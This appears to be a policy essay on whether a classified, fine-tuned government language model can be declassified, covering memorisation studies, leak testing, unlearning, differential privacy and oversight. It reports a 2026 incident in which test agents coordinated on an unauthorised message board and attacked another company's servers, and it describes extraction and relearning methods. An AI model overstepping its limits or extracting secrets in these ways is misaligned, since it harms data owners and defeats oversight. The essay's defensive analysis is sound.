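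Restrictions on commercial models can end much sooner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, recounts that on 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter came three days after Fable 5's launch and cited national security and a dispute over a security flaw. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restriction for one of the models within three weeks.

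The comparison is imperfect, because an export control limits who may use a product and does not turn its contents into state secrets. The Commerce Department could withdraw its letter without asking three other agencies what the model had learned from their files. Anthropic also had paying customers and a strong reason to argue, and the suspension alarmed allied governments whose users had lost access overnight. An agency that keeps the example model secret for another year faces no such pressure, because nobody outside notices that anything is missing.

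### More money and a stronger Archivist

Most declassification offices have much more to review than before but the same resources, according to slides presented to the Public Interest Declassification Board (2024). Digital records will make this worse. The Clinton presidential library holds about 4 terabytes of them and the Obama library about 250, according to an earlier board report cited in *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024). The example model's weights would add only 0.2 terabytes, but reviewers would have far more to read in its logs, which would grow by 25 million answers a year.

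Harper's 10% rule for declassification spending would pay for more reviewers, but the money could not overturn an agency's refusal to declassify. Combest's objection about taking specialists from intelligence work also still applies. Agencies would calculate the secrecy costs that determine how much they must spend, which gives them a reason to keep their estimates low.

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she blames decades of delay on referrals from agency to agency, each of which does its own review. She proposes letting the Archivist declassify other agencies' records after 25 years, which would deal with refusals directly, and doubling the Archives' budget.

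The agencies' best reply is that an archivist cannot know whether a collection method described in 2026 is still in use in 2051. That is true of some reports, and it justifies giving the agencies a chance to object, but not unlimited time. Congress could treat silence after, say, a year as consent. An agency that overlooked an email might then expose an informant, so the rule would need an exception for human sources. Even with this rule, the example model would not be released before 2051.

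### Automated review

The State Department has the most experience with software that reviews old records. It trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions and applied it to 25-year-old diplomatic cables. In an early pilot on cables from late 1997, the model was 97% accurate, according to the official quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*. Klein reports that the system had reviewed more than 450,000 cables by August 2024, and the department was planning to publish more of them every month (U.S. Department of State, 2024).

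According to slides from the department's project, published by the National Academies, the developers set a threshold at which the model was about 99% accurate, and it made confident decisions on 61% of cables. People decided the rest and checked the results.

An accuracy of 99% is only slightly higher than a program would have achieved by approving every cable, since the same slides indicate that State declassified 98% of them, as far as its own secrets were concerned. The more important figure is how many of the other 2% the software would have let through, which can't be determined from overall accuracy.

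For the example model, such a tool could review the training reports, which are currently delaying the release of the weights. A person who reads 200 pages a day would need 20 years to review a million pages. If software settled 61% of them, the rest would take about eight years. If 1% of the software's decisions were wrong, it would misjudge about 6,100 pages. Some of those errors would be harmless, because they would only keep a page classified unnecessarily. But if the agency releases the weights once the last report is declassified, the weights might still reveal secrets from any page that was wrongly cleared. The tool could not inspect the weights themselves, because it learned from text that human reviewers had already judged, and no such examples exist for weights.

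Klein, a former chair of the government's privacy oversight board, raises a different objection, that foreign intelligence services could use their own language models to guess the redacted words in released documents from the surrounding text and the length of each black box. Stolen or leaked American documents would make good training material for this. Klein still opposes releasing much less, because the loss of public trust would be intolerable, and suggests that agencies test their own redactions with such models before release. The example model would suit a foreign service well because it was trained on a million pages of secret American reports. It might be good at filling in redactions in other reports even if it could not recite any of those it was trained on.

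The Air Force's ACME system could become the largest test of automated review. Lawrence reported that the department has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper alone. At State's 1% error rate, automated review would get 1.4 million of them wrong. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the outlet that most military information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and he shared Combest's worry about patterns across many harmless releases.

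The Air Force's stated need for ACME was to share data quickly enough for joint military operations, and public release is not the main purpose. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reported that the service asked companies for ideas on 28 August and gave them a week to reply. The system is also supposed to manage declassification guidance, but the department could meet its goal by moving secrets faster between people with clearances. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout had begun. The Air Force does not appear to have published any test results. Any it does publish will need separate figures for secrets wrongly released and harmless pages wrongly withheld, because a single accuracy figure could be the same for ACME as for a program that approves everything.

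## Checking whether the weights still hold secrets

Tools such as ACME are designed to assess text, but the example model's weights are 100 billion numbers. They contain no lines of text that a reviewer could find and black out, and reading them at one number a second would take about 3,200 years.

During training, a program takes a short stretch of a report, checks how well the model predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusts a large share of the weights to improve the prediction. The next stretch adjusts the same weights again. After a million pages, each weight is the sum of a huge number of small changes that nobody can separate. A name that the model can recite is therefore not stored in any one place in the file. Setting some of the weights to zero would spoil many unrelated answers and might leave the name intact.

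Reviewers can still collect other evidence by trying to extract secrets from the model, or by showing from how the agency trained it that few or no secrets got in.

### How much a model can store

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training text or facts, rather than general patterns such as grammar. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured it in bits. A model that predicts a text well can compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to record. Any saving beyond what general knowledge of such texts would allow counts as memorised. The researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences that had no patterns to learn, so that general learning would not affect the measurement. As they added sequences, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per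 weight.

At that rate, 100 billion weights could store 360 billion bits, or 45 gigabytes, which is more than 22 times the size of the secret reports. This is a large extrapolation, since the example model is 5,000 times larger than the biggest model in that experiment. The number of bits per weight also depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 using random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates between 2 and 4. But even at 0.8 bits per weight, the example model could store 10 gigabytes, so capacity alone cannot rule out that it still holds secrets.

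The company's own training has already used some of that room, so *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) is a better guide to how much fine-tuning can add. It reports that adapters, the separate files of changes that an agency could use as supplements, stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. That would be about 10 megabytes for a typical adapter on a model with 7 billion weights.

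Suppose the agency had used an adapter with 300 million weights, which could store roughly 75 to 130 megabytes. The reports total 2 gigabytes, but if the company's model could already predict them well enough to compress them to one bit per character, they would take up 250 megabytes, and the adapter could hold between a third and a half of them. An adapter a hundred times smaller could still store an informant's name.

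### What models retain in practice

Models rarely use all this room for copying. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. They gave each model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 tokens (word fragments) exactly, then repeated this throughout each book. They counted a probability of at least one in a thousand as a successful extraction.

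Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the larger collection that the books came from. Yet passages covering about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel met the test for memorisation, and the researchers used the model to regenerate a nearly exact copy of the book from its opening words. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a low average, because a model could still have memorised the one report that identifies an informant.

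Famous books appear on the internet in many copies and quotations, and repetition makes text much easier to recover from a model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the models the text that came before each secret and checked whether they completed it. In a follow-up on Google's Gemma 2, they tested the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. They recovered none of the secrets when each appeared once, 36% at five appearances, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. Recovery rates varied widely between models, and at ten appearances they ranged from almost zero for Gemma 3 to 64% for Llama 3.2.

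A model may retain part of a secret even when testers fail to recover it. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each carrying 26.4 bits of information. After a number appeared once in the training set, the adapter had stored 4.5 of those bits on average, roughly enough to cut 100 million possibilities to 4.4 million. After 16 appearances, it had stored 23.8 bits, which leaves about six possibilities.

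The same adapter stored none of the planted secrets when Tan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. The model almost never produced a secret by chance, so training almost never rewarded it for one. An agency might prefer this method for its most sensitive material, although the result comes from two artificial tasks on a model with half a billion weights.

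One source's code name might appear in hundreds of intelligence reports, and writers copy paragraphs from one cable to the next. However, the agency cannot estimate its own risk from these experiments, because all the fine-tuned models were much smaller than the example model. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that larger models revealed more personal data before fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount revealed by models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

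### Testing for leaks

The agency has a great advantage over an outside attacker because it has the reports and can check every answer against them. Testing every report would also be feasible. Cooper and colleagues used 394 processor-days for just over 3,000 experiments, most of which tested one model on one book. The two gigabytes of reports are about as long as 4,000 books, so one pass over them would take roughly 500 processor-days, or several times that for a model this large. A cluster of 100 processors could finish within weeks.

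The testers would need a comparison, because a model can complete a standard phrase in a report it was not trained on. Cooper and colleagues ran their procedure on books published after the Llama models' training and extracted only popular quotations and stock text such as copyright notices. The agency could do the same with similar reports kept out of the training data.

Testers need to ask the model questions as well as have it complete passages. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that how much text a model has memorised word for word does not necessarily predict what it will reveal in answer to ordinary questions. If 3,000 reports all depend on one tapped cable, the model might learn that the cable is tapped without being able to recite any of the reports. Testers could turn every entry in the agency's classification guides into questions and put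 them to both the fine-tuned example model and the company's original. Any secret that only the fine-tuned model gets right has probably come from the reports.

One confirmed recovery is enough to block release, but recovering nothing shows only that the testers' own methods failed. For example, when Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B short passages, they exposed about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, while longer passages exposed nearly 80%. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that training a model further on new data can also bring out memorised text that ordinary questioning misses, and describes recovering parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT in this way. Anyone who downloads the example model could retrain it as they liked, for decades, with methods that nobody has invented yet.

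Several statistical shortcuts can detect that a text influenced a model, but Noor and colleagues found them poor at predicting which secrets the model would reveal. The best scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Using these measures, Morris and colleagues could sometimes tell quite reliably whether a text had been in the training data, even when they could not extract any of it. This is a different kind of leak, since a foreign service that had bought what it believed to be a stolen American report might use the released weights to check whether it was genuine.

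### Unlearning

If testers find a secret, the agency may want to remove it and keep the rest of the model. Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most direct method runs training in reverse on the secret passages, which makes the model worse at predicting them, and trains it normally on other text to preserve its other skills. Another method estimates how the secret passages changed the weights and subtracts that change.

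*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six unlearning methods and found that they tended to fail, either because a reworded question brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge or because the method damaged the model's answers generally.

Later training can also undo unlearning by accident. *BLUR* (2025) applied three unlearning methods and then trained the models a little more on other text. Some of the lost knowledge came back in every case, even when the new text had little to do with it, and more came back when the text was closely related. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces such failures to syntax. Intelligence reports follow fixed templates, so training on a few harmless reports in the same format might help to revive the secret ones. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge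 rather than erase it.

Better methods may well appear, but the agency would still have to check that they had worked on its own model by testing for leaks, and those tests cannot prove that nothing remains. The only certain way to erase the reports from the example model is to restore the company's original weights, which also removes everything useful that the model learned from the reports.

### Differential privacy

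Stronger assurance has to come from the training itself. Differentially private training mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. At each step, the training program caps each record's influence on the weights, then adds random noise to hide what remains.

The standard definition, as in the lecture by Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For a training method M and any set S of possible finished models, it requires that

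Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a model in the set S. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the extra record can change that probability. At ε = 0, the record can change it by at most δ. At ε = 2, apart from δ, the record can make an outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit, and a careful developer keeps it far below one divided by the number of records.

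Suppose a spy thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain report was in the training data. If ε = 2 and δ is negligible, studying the model can raise the spy's confidence to 88% at most. At ε = 5, the limit is above 99%.

Unlike a leak test, the limit does not depend on the method of attack. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that it holds even against someone who has the weights, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) states that it holds whatever else the attacker knows. Later changes to the finished model cannot weaken it. An agency needs this guarantee because it cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

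Google tested the method at scale with VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it trained this way from the start and published in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the limit as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's researchers sampled about a million training passages and detected no memorisation. The method made the model less capable. It scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40%. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

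Diwan, Wang and Alabi then ran a harder test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in a well-known public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model about twice the size. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Google's limit covers one sequence, Google warns in its report that repeated sequences count separately, and a random sample contains few of the passages that appear many times in a model's training data.

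Repetition does so much damage because removing a fact that appears in k records means changing all k of them, which raises the limit from e^ε to e^(kε). The table shows the effect at ε = 2 for a spy who initially puts the chance that the reports contain a particular fact at one in a thousand. The table leaves out δ, which also grows.

| Records containing the fact | Largest change in the odds | Highest chance the spy could reach |
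|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.7% |
| 2 | 55 times | 5% |
| 3 | 403 times | 29% |
| 5 | 22,000 times | 96% |
| 10 | 485 million times | Practically certain |

These are upper limits, and a real spy would usually learn much less. But an agency that relied on the guarantee could promise nothing useful about a fact that appears in ten records. It might not be able to promise much about even a single report, because Google's sequences hold about 4,000 characters each and a ten-page report would fill at least five of them.

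The agency could add more noise. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) calculates that giving someone with K records the same protection as someone with one takes K times as much noise. The agency could also treat all the reports from one informant as a single record and cap their combined influence, an approach that *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes for data grouped by user. But a report may concern an informant, a satellite and a planned raid, and each of those secrets would need a different grouping.

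In Noor and colleagues' experiment, private training at ε = 5 protected secrets much better than the theory guarantees. They recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. However, the models had also learned less, so they had less to leak. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and VaultGemma's from 54% to 32%. Gemma 2's fell less, from 87% to 74%, so the loss of accuracy varies by model.

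An agency also cannot rely on a supplier's private training to protect its own reports. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

A reviewer who receives a privacy guarantee should ask what counts as one record and how often the most damaging secrets are repeated in the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, gives advice on judging such guarantees. The reviewer should also test the model itself, because *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that models trained under the same guarantee can leak different amounts, and that the differences grow with model size and the density of secrets in the data.

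### Retraining without the secrets

The cleanest solution is to start again from the company's original weights and fine-tune them only on reports that have since become public. The new weights cannot reveal secret reports that were not used to train them. Reviewers would only have to check a list of documents, which they already know how to do, instead of proving that 100 billion numbers hold no secrets.

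*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale. It trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and others with hazardous material filtered out. It reports that filtering built safeguards that resist tampering. The most resistant version combined strong filtering with other safeguards added after training. Filtering has an advantage over unlearning because later training cannot revive what a model never learned, though someone who has the missing material can still teach it to the model.

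The computing needed to retrain a fine-tuned model is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The 2 gigabytes of reports come to about 500 million tokens, so one pass through them with the example model would take 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about nine days on one modern data-centre processor. At a commercial rent of $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $600. A secure facility would charge more, but the leak tests would still cost far more than the retraining. Training a state-built model with 100 billion weights from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take 20,000 times as much computing and cost about $12 million at the same hourly rate.

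Sorting the reports is expensive when staff have to reread a million pages. If the agency recorded each report's marking and declassification date when it trained the model, a database search can do most of the sorting. The search will repeat any errors in the markings, and a public report may contain a fact that is still secret elsewhere, so a model retrained on the public reports also needs leak tests.

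To avoid the wait, agencies might have a language model rewrite the secret reports without the sensitive details, but reviewers would still have to clear the rewritten reports like any other documents. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* warns that rewritten text is not automatically private and that traces of the originals may remain detectable.

Retraining has a drawback for historians. If half the reports are public in 2036, a model trained on that half may be good enough for most users, but it would not be the model that advised the agency's staff in 2027. Someone investigating a particular mistake would need the original model's weights, or at least records of its output.

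### Abilities that are dangerous without secrets

A model can be free of secrets and still be too dangerous to publish, so its skills need a separate test. If the example model had become very good at finding flaws in naval communications software, an enemy could use that skill without learning anything about the reports the model was trained on.

Testers should compare the example model with what an enemy could already download. They should give the example model, the company's original and the best public models the same problems and tools. They should also train each model further on the task, because a downloader could do so. A model's refusal of dangerous requests should count for little, since anyone with the weights can train it to comply.

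The example model solved 150 of the 200 problems on the secret test. If a public model solved 148, the difference could easily be due to chance, and secrecy would protect almost nothing. If the best public model solved only 100, the agency would have a good reason to delay declassification even if the weights contained no secrets, and it should repeat the test each year.

A comparison on 200 problems may miss the one skill that matters, and a small average advantage could hide a large one at a single task. Specialists should look at what the model does best, problem by problem, before they accept the total score. They should also test the exact file that the agency plans to release, because retraining can strengthen or weaken a model's abilities.

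### A procedure for clearing the example model

The steps below put the cheap checks that can end the process early before the expensive ones.

1. Identify the exact file, and list every report used to train it. If any contained Restricted Data, bring in the Energy Department before going further.
2. Test the model's abilities against those of public models. If it is dangerously ahead, stop and repeat the test in a year.
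3. Separate the reports that are now public from those that are still secret. If none are still secret, go to step 6.
4. Search the existing weights for the remaining secrets, using both passages and questions. If testers confirm even one, reject these weights and go to step 5. If they find none, keep the weights as a candidate only if the agency trained them with differential privacy and the guarantee covers whole facts, including those that recur across reports.
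5. Otherwise, retrain from the company's original weights on the public reports alone.
6. Have a team that did not build the model repeat the leak and ability tests on the file intended for release.
7. Send the results to every agency and company with a say, and release only the file they approved.

Most fine-tuned models will go through step 5. If the agency does not want to release the old weights, it may skip step 4, which costs more.

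Almost every step depends on something the agency has to save or prepare at the start. It needs the company's original weights, and the contract should allow it to keep a copy because the licence may otherwise require it to delete them. It also needs the training code and settings, and a list of the reports showing each one's originator, marking, declassification date and number of appearances in the training data. If it used differential privacy, it must also record ε, δ and what it counted as one record.

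Before training, the agency should hold back a few thousand similar reports for later comparison. It should also plant some invented secrets among the real ones, repeating each a known number of times. Recovering an invented code name in 2036 would show that the weights leak secrets, without exposing anybody. The agency might also keep a second model for comparison. *TRAP* (2026) describes a measure of memorisation that needs only two models, while some older methods needed hundreds.

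Finally, the agency should record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer ten years later could then use it to confirm which model is on the disk. The original weights, the reports and the invented secrets would fit on one drive, which the agency would have to guard as closely as the reports.

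## What secrecy costs public scrutiny

Anyone can look for faults in a public model. Users try things the developers never thought of, compare notes online, and tell reporters when something goes badly wrong. Until an agency clears the example model for release, classification keeps most of these people from examining it, although some official overseers can still get access.

### Who can look inside

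Inspectors general, congressional committees and testers with clearances keep some access to a classified model. Independent researchers and the press have none, and judges seldom get any, though all three groups have uncovered serious problems in the past.

| Overseer | Access to a classified model | An earlier finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Yes, within their own agencies | 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser (2019) |
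| Congressional committees | Whatever the agency shows them | The CIA had given inaccurate accounts of its interrogation programme (2014) |
| Cleared testers | The model and its test results | More than 800 unresolved faults in the F-35 fighter (2021) |
| Independent researchers | None | How OpenAI's AI agents organised an attack on another company (2026) |
| Courts | Rarely, and in private | The mass collection of Americans' phone records was unlawful (2015) |
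| The press | None, except through leaks and records requests | A drone strike in Kabul had killed an aid worker and his family (2021) |

In the Kabul case, the military watched the aid worker's car from the air for about eight hours and wrongly believed he was preparing a bombing. Reporters from *The New York Times*, who had none of the secret video, talked to his colleagues and found security camera footage suggesting that the supposed explosives were containers of water. A week later the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If a classified model had picked the target, the reporters could still have shown that the target was wrong, but they could not have found out why the model chose it.

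In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy about AI, says the groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They reconstructed how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and how some 700 had joined the attack, and they published their analysis within about six weeks of the incident. If the agents had been running on a classified network, the transcripts would probably have been classified too, and neither group could have published anything without the government's approval.

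Judges can read secret evidence in private, but only after someone brings a case. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. That June a leak revealed a different programme that collected phone records in bulk, and people who sued over it could show that it covered them. Someone whom the example model wrongly flagged as a threat would probably never learn that a model was involved.

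Reporters can file records requests, but many no longer do so for anything due sooner than a book, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, is suing the Defense Department for records of how senior military officials use generative AI. The Democracy Defenders Fund announced the lawsuit in *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

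### A framework shown only to companies

One dispute over AI secrecy in 2026 concerned models that the government does not own. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

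The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and could help choose those partners. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

That month, the public also lost a source of test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. Even before the pause, the government's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial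 Intelligence* (2026).

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the AI model evaluation framework was finished but would not describe it. The official reportedly added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went over it the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios pointed out in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that allied governments outside the process would have to guess at its contents like everyone else.

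*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Several critics accepted part of the national security argument. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also accepts that some portions might have to stay secret, but calls on the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

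Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records from four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It asked only for material it believed to be unclassified, such as the framework's text, the terms of participation and the criteria for getting early access. It argued that the answers would soon be out of date because developers were releasing frontier models every few weeks or months. Congress also had to decide, possibly by 30 September, whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, depended on those protections. According to the complaint, Congress had not seen the clearinghouse's rules.

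The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus learned little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered or who could read it.

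In its full answer on 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the government's index of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with the group. A week later, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were valid.

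Some of this material is classified, and some of it the government has simply chosen not to release.

| Material | Classified? | Reason given for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks | Yes, under the June order | National security |
| The framework, 7 pages | "Unclassified" in August, withheld as classified in October | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice |
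| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages | Withheld as classified | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |
| Draft executive order discussing legal authority, 7 pages | Not according to the index | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | Unknown | None, because the index lists no such record |
| Commerce Department reports on models | No, it used to publish them | A pause while the June order took effect |

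The government's account of the framework is hard to follow. The national security exemption applies only if the document is properly classified, so perhaps the official who spoke in August was mistaken, or somebody classified the framework afterwards. If somebody classified it after Protect Democracy's request, a senior official had to be personally involved. If it was already classified on 4 August, every company representative who read it needed a clearance. Officials may have withheld a few secret passages at the meeting, but the government maintains that it cannot separate any part of the seven pages for release.

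The letter's description of the harm is also odd. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, officials predicted "grave damage to national security", which matches neither the "serious" damage standard for Secret information nor the "exceptionally grave" damage standard for Top Secret.

The other exemptions fit the framework only loosely. The 2015 law protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government, but the government wrote the framework itself. The exemption for deliberations and legal advice is meant for the government's internal papers, but officials had gone over the framework with a group of companies.

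Still, some of the secrecy makes sense. A developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service with the list of trusted partners would know which companies to break into for early access to a model with strong hacking skills. The list also came from customer lists that the AI companies had supplied in confidence. But these reasons don't explain why the public cannot know how a company enters the process or disputes a decision. Officials could also keep the framework secret indefinitely by arguing that it is still changing, because they expect to revise it as the technology develops.

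Outsiders also have a reason to worry about favouritism. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) points out that the administration had already punished one AI company for insisting on limits to the use of its technology. The group does not allege that officials have rigged a review, but outsiders could not tell if they had without seeing the criteria.

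When a company releases one of these models, outsiders can at least test it and judge whether the government's review was any good. They could not do this for the example model, because they would have neither the tests nor the model.

### What NSPM-11 replaced

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The White House published the main text and promised a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. The Biden White House (2024) had also attached a classified annex to the memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced.

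NSPM-11 also rescinded the public guidance that went with the 2024 memorandum. The guidance prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing human control over a decision to use nuclear weapons, and required agencies to keep a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. The inventories were mainly for officials, so the change probably ended little regular reporting to the public. The loss of the published prohibitions matters more, because until June anyone who learned from a leak how an agency was using a model could check whether the guidance allowed it.

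A replacement policy, with its own reporting requirements, was also due by 3 September. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the policy or the reports. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Two senior officials would then review the methods "prior to publication, where appropriate", so they could decide to publish nothing.

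By early December there was no public sign of the annex or the test methods. The annex may well exist, because officials can finish a classified document without announcing it. The test methods could be late, under review, or complete and withheld. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, so they cannot know whether the agencies met their deadlines.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability. The memorandum makes commanders and the heads of agencies responsible, all of them inside the executive branch. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the promises about civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

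NSPM-11 weakens one outside check, the supplier's power to stop a use of its model that it objects to. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or substantially alter it without the government's approval. This is a sensible precaution for wartime, but a supplier understands its model better than most overseers do. Anthropic had tried to limit uses of its model by contract earlier in the year and lost the business.

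### Deeks's double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former lawyer in the Biden White House, describes the general problem. Citizens cannot see most of what national security agencies do, so they rely on others to oversee the agencies for them, including congressional committees, inspectors general, judges and the agencies' own lawyers. These overseers work largely by asking officials what they did and why.

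AI makes it harder for overseers to get useful answers from an agency. Even a model's developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. If an analyst approves a target because the model ranked it first, a committee can question the analyst and learn almost nothing about why the model ranked it first. The model's opacity therefore hampers the people who are supposed to check the agency on behalf of a public that secrecy has already excluded.

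Deeks wants stronger checks inside the secret system but does not conclude that agencies should give up AI. She has suggested treating the riskiest uses somewhat like covert action, which the President must approve and report to Congress.

Secrecy can also keep a model poorly understood for longer. Much of what is known about how models memorise text comes from researchers' experiments on public weights. An agency can use the same methods, but if fine-tuning on secret reports has given the example model an unusual fault, only the agency's own testers are looking for it.

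Deeks's argument is weaker where it assumes a model is harder to question than a person. Analysts also misremember their reasons, and some lie. A reviewer can give the example model, but not an analyst, the same report a thousand times, changing one detail each time to see which changes alter its answer. The logs also preserve every question and answer, while officials can talk in a corridor and leave no record. For somebody with full access, a classified model might be easier to audit than the office that uses it.

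### Whether cleared reviewers can replace the public

A small team of cleared experts with the weights, the logs and enough time might find more than thousands of outsiders typing questions into a website, and it need not reveal any secrets. This is the best argument for cleared evaluation as a substitute for public scrutiny. The US government tried something similar in 1993, when it let outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher.

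How well this works depends heavily on what the reviewers can see. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing on secret surveillance. Although he had a clearance, he felt unable to evaluate what he had heard because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator given a one-hour briefing on the example model would be in the same position.

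Even experts with direct access to the model could miss a rare fault. Suppose the example model makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of every 10,000. A team that asks 5,000 test questions has only about a 39% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The agency's 5,000 staff, who ask 25 million questions a year, would run into it about 2,500 times. But the average user would see it only once every two years and have no reason to suspect a pattern. Users of a public model would find one another online, but reviewers of a secret model need the logs to see the pattern, including logs from compartments that an agency would rather not open.

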